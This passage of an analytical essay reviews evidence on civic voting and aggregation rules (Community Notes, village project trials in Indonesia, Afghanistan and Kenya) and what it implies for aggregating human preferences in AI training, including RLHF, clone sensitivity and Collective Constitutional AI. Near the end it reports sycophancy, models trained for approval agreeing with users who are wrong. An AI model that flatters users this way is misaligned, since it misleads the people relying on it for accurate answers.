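The results on how contributors rate each other are more informative. After the switch, contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups, with the score falling from 0.74 to 0.65 on a measure where 1 is a perfect split. The share of relationships that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. Newcomers could have caused this pattern, since the number of people rating notes roughly doubled between the two periods, but the pattern was even stronger among contributors who were active in both.

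A recount could not have found that. Twitter had put a banner in the rating screen telling contributors that one-sided support was no longer enough, and they may have adjusted their behavior in response. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this because other things on the platform also changed.

They also found that the bridging rule decided fewer notes than the 84% rule would have. This matters a great deal because a note's effect depends strongly on its timing. Waiting for the camps to agree probably delays notes for hours, while a post does most of its spreading. If the 84% rule could show more notes within two hours, it might prevent more misleading reposts overall, even if each note were slightly less convincing. But it might also show more partisan attacks, and Republicans or Democrats might stop trusting the notes altogether.

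X could compare the two rules by randomly assigning posts to one or the other for a few months. It already records reposts, and it could ask readers of both sets of posts the questions from its 2022 survey.

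## Village trials in Indonesia, Afghanistan and Kenya

Researchers have randomly assigned villages in Indonesia, Afghanistan and Kenya to different ways of choosing real public projects. Most of these procedures used no software, only meetings or hand-counted ballots. The trials are still relevant to judging civic algorithms because the researchers measured outcomes that evaluations of algorithms rarely cover, such as which neighbourhoods got the projects and, in Kenya, how many infants died.

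### Meetings and direct votes in Indonesia

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports an experiment in 49 villages in a national development programme financed by a World Bank loan. Each year, every village proposed two small infrastructure projects, one from the village as a whole and one from its women, and a forum of several villages decided which to fund. Villages normally chose their proposals at meetings. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by direct vote instead, while the other 32 kept the meetings. Hamlets nominated projects in the same way in both groups.

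A typical meeting drew about 48 people from a village of 2,200, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads and chosen representatives. The direct votes drew 807 people on average, or 79% of those eligible, and the project with the most votes won. The trial therefore tests wider participation and does not compare two ways of counting the same ballots, as a comparison of the greedy rule and Equal Shares would.

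Olken surveyed five households in each village after the project was chosen. In villages with a direct vote, the share of people who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher. The share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher, and overall satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. The effect on matching people's wishes looks much smaller on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.059, because many people moved just one step on a four-step question.

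The villagers' opinions of the president and the village head did not change significantly, so the vote apparently had not just made people feel better about government in general.

The types of project changed much less. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the general projects chosen by direct vote and 61% of those chosen at meetings. Among the women's projects, roads and bridges made up 47% of those chosen by vote and 32% of those chosen at meetings, while irrigation made up 12% and 29%, but these differences were not statistically significant. With only 17 and 32 villages in the two groups, the margin of error on these differences is nearly 30 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a real change in what villages chose.

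Direct votes seemed to change where projects were located. General projects moved towards smaller and more central hamlets, and women's projects towards poorer ones, although the location effects taken together were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nearly everyone Olken interviewed would have preferred a second-best project in their own hamlet to their favourite type of project elsewhere, so the votes may have changed the part of the decision that villagers cared about most.

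### Did people like the vote or the project?

To test whether better locations or a better match with villagers' preferences could explain the rise in satisfaction, Olken adjusted the results for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's hamlet, and whether it was the respondent's favourite.

| Question, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Effect of the direct vote | Effect after adjusting for the project |
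|---|---|---|
| Did the choice match your wishes? | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Will it benefit you personally? | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| Was the chosen proposal fair? | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Are you satisfied with the programme? | 0.103 | 0.087 |

The adjustment removes between 15% and 33% of each effect, so most of the improvement seems to come from the procedure. This estimate is less reliable than the main comparison because villages were randomly assigned a procedure but not a project. People also named their favourite nominated project only after the choice was made, when some may already have come to prefer the winner.

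Men had no vote on the women's projects, and their answers about whether the project matched their wishes hardly changed (0.010), while women's answers improved (0.071). Olken takes this as a sign that participation itself raises satisfaction. But the gap between the two effects is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The survey took place before the forum had funded anything, so the villagers were also judging a proposal. The forum later funded 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects. People in the direct-vote villages were 16 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute labour, but the study ended before anyone could check whether they did.

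The trial is still good evidence that a procedure can make people happier with a decision without noticeably changing it. A rise in satisfaction, like the one in Aarau, is therefore not enough to show that a rule selects better projects. Greater satisfaction may be valuable in itself, particularly if it lasts after the hamlets that lost have gone a few years without a road.

### How villagers adapted to the vote

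Two of Olken's findings help in judging recounts of old ballots. Each hamlet had the same number of representatives in the meetings, whereas each person counted equally in the direct vote. The vote should therefore have favored large hamlets, but the general projects tended to move to smaller ones. Olken's fieldwork suggests that large hamlets tried to win alone, while small ones understood that they needed allies. A calculation that assumed everybody would vote for their own hamlet would have predicted the opposite result.

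In North Sumatra, the nominations changed as well. Hamlets proposed projects after learning which procedure their village would use, and those in direct-vote villages proposed more roads, the most popular type of project, and fewer water and sanitation projects. This is weak evidence because only five villages there had a direct vote, but it is what a critic of recounts would expect.

A new procedure can also change political deals that don't appear in a list of winning projects. One village head had planned to use the meeting to steer a project to Hamlet Five, whose support he needed in the next election. When his village got a direct vote instead, he persuaded Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for Hamlet Four later. Lobbying generally increased in the direct-vote villages, though Olken found no systematic evidence that leaders compensated voters.

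### Elite influence in Afghanistan

The Afghan trial was about five times as large and showed a clearer change in the decisions. Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, randomly assigned 250 villages to choose projects either by secret-ballot referendum or at consultation meetings. The referendums reduced local elites' influence over the type and location of projects.

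In Indonesia, the direct vote moved the women's projects to poorer hamlets. It also shifted them towards the types of project that village leaders preferred, although this result was only borderline significant. Olken suspects that leaders had more control over the nominations in poorer hamlets. If so, a poor woman could vote for a project near her home, but it might be a road when she would rather have had clean water. Designers of budget votes should therefore consider who writes the list of projects as well as how the votes are counted.

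Most advocates of direct voting probably want weaker elite influence, but that does not guarantee better projects. A village leader may want a bridge because it leads to his own fields, or because he knows the old one is about to collapse. To tell whether the referendums led to better choices, researchers would have to follow the projects and see who used them.

Afghan villagers who had a referendum also had a better opinion of the local economy and local governance. An earlier draft, *Does Direct Democracy Limit Resource Capture?* (2011), reported higher satisfaction too. This matches the Indonesian result, but it is weaker evidence on whether satisfaction can rise without a change in the decision, because in Afghanistan both changed. The villagers' opinions of the economy also don't show that anyone became richer.

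### Vouchers and a Chinese experiment

BenYishay and co-authors tested a procedure somewhat like Equal Shares. Some communities received a block grant for public goods. In others, each household received vouchers that it could either contribute to a public good or exchange, at a discount, for a capital good of its own. The vouchers increased participation, changed what the money bought and made people more satisfied with the result.

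But a household that disliked every public project could still get something from its voucher, while a losing voter in Aarau could not. That option may explain some of the satisfaction, so the result does not apply directly to a budget vote.

A large field experiment in China compared communities that used participatory budgeting with others that did not. According to a summary in the Public Policy Bulletin (2025), average satisfaction with government policies was 4.91 in the first group and 4.79 in the second. This difference is small, at most about 3% of the range if the scale started at 1 and went up to 5 or higher. Residents of the participating communities also took more pride in their community and believed more strongly that the government was responsive to them.

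But they saw more need for improvement by the central government, averaging 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. Their demands on local government did not change significantly. Participation may have raised their expectations. If so, an evaluator who treated every new demand as a sign of failure would misread the result. The experiment can't show which form of participatory budgeting works best, because its comparison group had no participatory budgeting.

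### Infant deaths in Kenya

Few evaluations of any civic procedure measure whether people's lives improved. Touchton and Grillos (2026), in *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, did so in Elgeyo-Marakwet, a rural county in Kenya with about 2,000 villages. They selected 200 villages at random and assigned each to one of three ways of choosing a health project worth about $1,000, such as latrines, water pipes or handwashing stations:

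- In 67 consultation villages, the researchers surveyed households and chose the project that ranked highest. There was no meeting.
- In 67 voting villages, residents came to a public meeting and chose by secret ballot, with very little discussion.
- In 66 deliberation villages, residents discussed the options with a trained facilitator, tried to reach agreement and then confirmed the choice by secret ballot.

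The other 1,800 or so villages kept the county's usual procedure and were the comparison group. Touchton and Grillos report that infant mortality fell by 22% on average in the 200 villages relative to the comparison villages, by 29% with deliberation and by 27% with voting. The underlying rates, in deaths before age one per 1,000 live births, are as follows.

| | Before | After | Fall | Fall beyond that in the comparison villages |
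|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison villages | 14.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 | |
| Consultation | 14.1 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Voting | 15.3 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Deliberation | 14.9 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

Dividing the last column by the starting rates gives almost exactly the headline percentages for voting and deliberation, and about 11% for consultation.

Data on deaths came mainly from the register of births and deaths that a community health worker keeps in each village. The researchers digitised these registers with the county health office and checked them against the health ministry's aggregated data. They acknowledge that families may not report every death. Missing deaths would not bias the comparison if they were equally common in all groups, but a project that brought health workers into closer contact with families could change how many deaths the workers recorded.

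Touchton and Grillos give significance levels but no confidence intervals. Their claim that the projects prevented about 30 infant deaths in a year allows a rough estimate of one. At the rates in the table, that claim implies about 9,000 births in the 200 villages. With that many births, chance variation in the number of deaths gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 39% for the average reduction. The real interval is probably wider, since deaths in the same village may share a cause, such as a contaminated well.

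Even 9,000 births may be an overestimate, since it implies 45 births a year per village, and the baseline survey covered about 150 households in each. Fewer births would mean fewer deaths to compare and a less certain result.

The trial began as a study of satisfaction and people's willingness to maintain the project, not of infant deaths. *How Does Participatory Budgeting Impact Citizens' Behavior Towards Local Public Goods*, an earlier description by Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the fieldwork, lists those outcomes for a planned 140 villages and does not mention mortality. The villages began choosing projects in 2021, according to *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, a project page from ICLD, the Swedish centre that financed the mortality research in 2025.

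Adding an outcome later does not undo the random assignment. But researchers who can look at several outcomes and nine years of records have more chances to find a striking result, so a second trial with infant mortality chosen as an outcome in advance would provide much stronger evidence than the first.

### Participation or a $1,000 health project?

The comparison with the other 1,800 villages mixes the effect of participation with the effect of the project. Touchton and Grillos write that they set the $1,000 to match what the county normally spends on development in a village each year, and that the comparison villages had equal county funding. They don't report what the county actually spent in either group or say clearly whether the $1,000 replaced the usual spending or added to it.

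Even with equal budgets, the 200 villages were certain to get something for health within six months of choosing it, while a comparison village might have got a road, or nothing that year. The trial also spent $700 to $1,100 per village on running the process, and it included a long health survey, an opening ceremony and a day of maintenance work. Any of these could have affected how people cared for their infants or their water supply.

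The trial would have tested participation more fairly if it had included villages that received a $1,000 health project chosen by officials. If infant mortality had fallen just as much there, the latrines and water pipes would explain the drop, rather than participation. The closest group in the trial was the consultation group, where people's only part in the decision was to answer a survey. Mortality still fell more there than in the comparison villages.

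In another Kenyan trial, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*) found that one-time payments of $1,000 to poor households led to 48% fewer infant deaths. In Elgeyo-Marakwet, $1,000 had to cover a whole village, or less than $7 per household surveyed, yet the reported reduction is nearly half as large. This is possible, because clean water can do a lot of good for little money, but it is surprising enough to need strong evidence.

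### Consultation, voting or deliberation

A city that has already decided to fund projects needs to know which procedure to use. The relevant comparison is among the three groups, rather than with villages outside the trial, because the villages were assigned to the groups at random and all received projects of about the same value. But with 3,000 births in each group, the rates after the projects correspond to about 35 deaths with consultation, 31 with voting and 29 with deliberation, and any of these counts could easily differ by 10 by chance.

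Touchton and Grillos report that voting and deliberation each did significantly better than consultation, but they found no significant difference between voting and deliberation. The advantage over consultation is hard to reconcile with such small differences, and part of it comes from the starting rates. Mortality fell by 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 in the voting villages than in the consultation villages, but 1.2 of that is because the voting villages started higher, and an unusually high rate tends to fall anyway.

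Their explanation for the differences is also inconsistent. They report that the three groups chose broadly similar projects and infer that the process must have made people more willing to act together. Later they write that deliberation villages chose more cost-effective projects, which had a greater effect on health.

The evidence on acting together is contradictory too. Touchton and Grillos report that an average of 87 residents turned up for the maintenance day in deliberation villages, 74 in voting villages and 51 in consultation villages. But *Varieties of Participation and Investment in Local Public Goods* (Grillos and Touchton 2026), a registered report (reviewers approved its design before the results were known), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In what appears to be the same trial, it found that consultation led to more long-run investment in the projects than the procedures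 with public meetings did. The researchers measured investment in several ways, so both findings could be correct, but the mortality study's argument depends on meetings making people look after their projects better.

The advice to governments omits this uncertainty. In *Designing Participation for Better Health Outcomes*, a policy brief on the trial, Touchton and Grillos recommend moving beyond consultation and describe voting as a cheap method with large health gains.

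The results on perceived fairness are clearer. In the deliberation villages, 91% of respondents called the process fair, compared with 84% in the voting villages and 68% in the consultation villages. In the comparison villages, 44% called the county's usual procedure fair. As in Indonesia, people preferred procedures that gave them more say, even though the groups chose similar projects. Whether or not a vote saves lives, a government that wants residents to accept its decisions has a good reason to hold one.

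Finding out which procedure saves more lives would require a much larger trial. It would need roughly 100,000 births in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 11.6 and 10.3 deaths per 1,000. Walker and colleagues collected data on just over 100,000 births in total. Two voting rules that divide the same city budget would probably differ even less in their effect on infant deaths. A trial of Equal Shares would therefore have to measure more direct results of the projects, such as how many residents use a new park or how far they live from one.

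## What the evaluations support about training AI

After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer and colleagues argued for using social choice in AI training. Training already merges conflicting judgments, in a form they call "rather intransparent or flawed", so they argue that developers should deliberately choose a rule for merging them, with help from social choice researchers, who have studied such rules since the 1950s.

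The researchers expect a fairer system, more accurate feedback on questions of fact, and broader acceptance. They cite theoretical work on when voting tends to find the truth to support the claim about accuracy, but offer no such support for fairness or acceptance. They do not use results from any civic deployment as evidence for these gains.

Their main proposal adds an explicit voting step to RLHF. In one version, several people rank the same responses, a stated rule merges their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict each person's ratings from that person's characteristics, and developers combine the predictions for a representative sample of everyone affected. The proposal doesn't specify which rule to use, but the choice can change the outcome. In the paper's example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules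 each pick a different winner.

### How reward learning counts votes

Standard reward learning already comes close to using one of these rules. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an election method. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last.

Annotators are the people who judge a model's outputs. Suppose 60 of them rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and another 40 rank them B, C, A.

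| | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Borda picks B, but majority comparison picks A because 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A to both B and C.

In practice, annotators usually compare two responses at a time, and developers fit a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. It gives each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that someone prefers y to z with probability

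1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

No set of rewards can reproduce all three comparisons in this example. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit is a reward of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, though only the differences between these rewards matter.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
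| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the model's average win rates match the data, at 60% for A and 70% for B. The fitting procedure forces this match for every response, so a response that wins more often on average gets a higher reward. The average win rate is the Borda total rescaled, here by dividing the points by 200.

The next stage of training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If A, B and C start equally likely, B's probability rises to 51% with β = 1 and 82% with β = 5. Without the penalty, the model always gives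 the Borda winner, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains.

This doesn't make Borda a bad rule. B is the first or second choice of all 100 annotators, while A is the last choice of 40. If the 60 like B almost as much as A, and the 40 strongly dislike A, most people would probably call B the better answer. But if the 60 strongly dislike B, A looks better. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only comparisons can distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and note the classic complaint that this rewards bland ones.

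More worryingly, the result depends on which other responses the annotators happened to see. B wins only because it beats C so easily. If nobody had generated C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Adding three close paraphrases of A to the original list would also make A win, provided that annotators treat them as equally good, because B would then lose to four responses instead of one. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so the number of paraphrases in a sample may have little to do with what people want. Social choice theorists identified this weakness, called sensitivity to clones, long before anyone trained a chatbot. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, though someone still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

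A step that looks like data cleaning can also change the aggregation rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the individual labels on each comparison with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. A beats both of the others and comes first. Two developers could therefore ask the same 100 people the same questions, both report using RLHF, and train their models towards different answers.

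Other methods do not use a single reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that its answers do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons with any rival model's, and in this example it would always choose A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes alignment in proportion to the population, which might mean giving answer A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. This is closer in spirit to Equal Shares. A theorem can show which rule has the smallest worst-case loss under stated assumptions, but choosing between these aims also requires deciding what the model is for.

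### Recounts of preference data

Each kind of civic evidence has a counterpart in AI training.

| In a city | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Recount: apply another rule to ballots already cast | Refit stored preference data under another rule |
| Survey: ask voters, including losers, about the decision | Ask the people a model affects about its behaviour |
| Trial: assign places at random to different rules | Assign users at random to models trained under different rules |

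A recount is harder to do for a language model than for a budget. Recounting Warsaw's votes produces a list of projects, but refitting preference data produces only a new set of rewards. Researchers then have to train a model on those rewards and find a way to measure what changed.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used stored comparisons to rank existing models without training new ones. They began with maximal lotteries, a rule that gives each model a probability of selection so that no other mixture of models beats the resulting mixture on average in pairwise comparisons. They found that this rule can favour models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. In the example with 100 annotators, it would give A all the probability, which is the worst result for the 40.

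Their alternative, robust lotteries, chooses the mixture with the best worst-case result across plausible shifts in the preference data. For example, B would beat A if the group of 40 really made up 55% of users. On large datasets, robust lotteries gave more reliable win rates across annotators and a stable set of top models. The rule did well on something close to what it was designed to optimise, as Leximin did on the lowest chance of selection. The study also can't show how a model trained under either rule would behave.

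*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) provides a more direct test. It compares how much toxicity fell when models were fine-tuned using each of five ways of handling disagreement between raters.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep all of them | −0.242 |
| Take the average | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
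| Pick one at random | −0.146 |
| Require full agreement | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting and consensus filtering discard. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern, because keeping every rating supplies several labels per response, while requiring full agreement removes any response that divided the raters. But averaging, majority voting and random choice each leave one label per response, so the amount of data can't easily explain why averaging reduced toxicity about 45% more than majority voting, and the rule for handling disagreement probably made a difference too.

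However, comparing these rules by toxicity is likely to favor averaging. Suppose two of five raters call a response toxic. Majority voting labels it acceptable, while averaging labels it partly toxic and discourages the model from writing it. Averaging should therefore produce milder output, whether or not most raters want it. Majority voting might have done better if success had been measured by how closely the model followed the majority's wishes. As with the greedy rule and Equal Shares, the choice of metric could change which rule looks better.

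The same study varied other parts of the procedure, including the rating scale. Fine-tuning reduced toxicity with every scale, and a five-point scale reduced it most. A developer comparing aggregation rules therefore needs to keep the rating scale fixed, just as a city comparing budget rules should keep the ballot fixed.

### Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* is the closest link between a civic algorithm and a trained model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to gather principles for it. It builds on Constitutional AI, in which an AI uses a written list of principles to criticise outputs and choose between them. These AI judgements replace some of the human comparisons in RLHF.

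The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. The researchers started the conversation with 21 statements of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderation reduced the total number of statements to 275. The researchers then selected the statements with the highest group-aware consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, which set the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions.

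One model learned from this public constitution and another from Anthropic's standard one. The rest of the training was the same, including the random seeds, so any real difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
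| Harm comparison, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. It matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions.

The harm comparison is hard to interpret because the paper's table labels it "harmfulness" and the text "harmlessness". Depending on which is right, people found the public model either slightly safer or slightly less safe. An Elo gap of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. If each comparison were an independent win or loss, an 80% chance of detecting such a gap would require roughly 1,900 comparisons. The researchers collected 500 per pair of models, so the two models are best treated as tied on this measure.

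The experiment did not isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because the two constitutions were written by different people and shared only about half of their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, which could explain the lower bias. A single Anthropic employee who cared about those subjects might have written a constitution with the same effect.

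To test the bridging rule, the researchers would have needed a third model, trained on the statements that a simple majority vote would have selected from the same ballots. The difference might well have been small. On the median statement, about seven in eight voters would have been on the same side if nobody had passed, and the two rules would probably agree on most statements where opinion is that one-sided. The votes are public, so anyone can repeat the selection under another rule, although training another model costs more.

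*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reads the results as pointing towards more democratic alignment, but warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. That warning needs qualifying, because Polis found two opinion groups and every selected statement had broad support in both. Its score multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, so a statement scoring 0.723 needs estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each. But people who disagreed with most of their own group could still lose every vote.

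It is also unclear whether the trained model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle, and the project's researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this. They did find suggestive examples. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity, but the researchers had chosen prompts they expected to bring out differences between the models.

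Anthropic also recruited paid raters through a separate platform to compare the models, rather than asking the people who wrote the principles. In a survey comparable to Aarau's, researchers would show the 1,002 participants unlabelled answers from both models and ask which they preferred and whether they accepted the public model as the outcome of their votes. They would report separately on people whose favourite statements were not selected.

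A developer could go further by running a trial that randomly assigns consenting users, for several months, to models trained under different rules, with the outcomes chosen in advance. These might include factual errors in work done with the model and whether users from different political groups keep trusting it. Twitter's live test of Community Notes shows that a platform can run such an experiment during ordinary use. To test the aggregation rule, all the models would have to learn from the same annotators' judgments.

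### From votes to model behaviour

Civic results would carry over to AI training more easily if a trained model applied its aggregation rule as exactly as a counting program does. In Wieliczka, the program applied Equal Shares to every project on the ballot and produced the city's list of winning projects. A language model, however, has to answer questions that nobody judged. Halpern and colleagues write that its training must generalise to new responses, to new prompts and to people who were not asked.

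A voting rule's guarantees may not hold for a trained reward model. In the example with 100 annotators, everyone prefers B to C, and a reward model that can give each response its own score will rank B above C. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many responses share. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this type, which adds up weighted features, can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may rank a unanimous pair incorrectly. The proof does not show how often this happens. A developer would still have to check that a trained model follows unanimous preferences, which a city's voting rule guarantees.

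Qiu (2024) reports a more hopeful result in *Representative Social Choice*. The paper treats alignment as sampling pairs of people and issues, and calculates how many judgments are enough to represent a whole population. For yes-or-no issues, if the sample is large enough, the policy that agrees with the most sampled votes is close to the best available policy for everyone. Halving the permitted error takes slightly more than four times as many judgments. The required number also grows with the variety of policies the model could adopt, which is enormous for a large language model.

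The result also assumes that both the people and the issues are random samples from the relevant population. Developers often recruit annotators through online labour platforms, and the prompts may differ from what users later ask. If the samples are unrepresentative, collecting more judgments of the same kind won't correct the error.

Annotators may also have no stake in the answers they judge. Residents of Aarau voted on projects for their own city, while an annotator may compare two replies to someone else's question about a divorce or a cancer treatment. Assembly-selection algorithms can choose a more balanced group from those willing to take part, but a perfectly balanced panel of Americans still wouldn't represent users in Kenya. The evidence about Leximin also concerns only volunteers' chances of selection, not the quality of their judgments.

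Acceptance is the hardest gain to carry over to AI training, because training produces no single decision for the losing side to accept or reject. Supporters of Aarau's wild bee habitat could see from the list of winners that it had lost. A chatbot user sees one answer to her question and doesn't know which annotators disagreed about similar answers, or whether another aggregation rule would have changed the reply. She may also dislike the answer for reasons unrelated to aggregation, such as a factual mistake.

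People can inspect a published constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that Constitutional AI is easier for the public to understand and debate than RLHF, which relies on the opaque choices of crowdworkers. However, Polis doesn't ask people to weigh one statement against another, so the model had to resolve conflicts between the principles. Someone could accept both "be honest" and "be kind" but reject how the model combines them when she asks about her novel. Surveys would therefore have to cover the model's behaviour as well as the principles.

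### Better results or a different target

Advocates can show without civic trials that social choice is useful for describing the problem. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* applies the idea to all of AI development, from whether to build a system to the choice of training data and objectives. It offers social choice as a common language for these decisions and a source of stated criteria for judging how they are made. The approach can, for example, alert developers to the clone problem, a specific fault they can look for before they train anything. The paper presents no empirical studies of public involvement.

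The civic cases add evidence that these methods are feasible. Cities have run Equal Shares, organisers have drawn assemblies with Leximin, and Anthropic trained a working model on principles that the public chose through Polis, so developers can no longer plausibly object that such methods are too complicated to use.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the question of which values an AI should follow from the technical problem of making it follow them. RLHF and Constitutional AI address the technical problem, and either could use values chosen by experts or by the public. Showing that public input is feasible is therefore not enough. Anyone who defends it because it leads to better consequences must show that those consequences are achievable in AI alignment and that experts couldn't achieve them too, and a successful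 city budget can't show either.

They also question the usual argument for the expected gain in accuracy, which relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes independence, which annotators lack if they read the same news or share the same misconceptions. Experts voting among themselves could benefit from the same theorem. And it applies only to questions with a correct answer, which many disputes about values may not have. This last objection applies less to Conitzer and colleagues than to broader uses of the theorem, because they limit their claim about accuracy to questions of truthfulness.

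There may be reasons for public input other than better results. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument is that public input could prevent people from being illegitimately coerced through an AI's values. Defenders of this argument would have to show that an AI's alignment can coerce its users, that this would be illegitimate, that a democratic process would justify it, and that expert control could not avoid the problem. A survey in which people on the losing side say they accept a decision measures perceived legitimacy, and would not settle any of these points. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and favour combining them.

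Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train AI for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should not use aggregated preferences as the target at all. Their strongest evidence is sycophancy, the tendency of models trained for approval to agree with users who are wrong. They also cite surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. On such questions, a majority vote can be less accurate than one person's guess.

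No aggregation rule can solve that problem. If all 100 annotators prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, Borda, Copeland and Nash learning will all favour the flattering answer. Developers need to check factual claims against something other than annotators' approval, whichever rule they use for other judgements.

The objection is weaker against votes on principles than against ratings of individual answers. Kazeev and Phan accept that people say they want accuracy and honesty, but distinguish this from what people reward in the moment. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* voted for a model that is as unbiased and objective as possible, "regardless of topic". Asking about principles may therefore avoid some of the flattery that comparisons of answers reward. It may not help when people endorse principles that violate the proposed limits. Kazeev and Phan warn that a fair procedure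 could then make those principles seem respectable.

They also leave room within the limits for many legitimate disagreements, such as whether advice about a child's education should put more weight on earnings or independence. They would often leave such choices to the individual user. When everybody has to share one default, someone still has to choose it, and the 60 and the 40 may disagree about which one.
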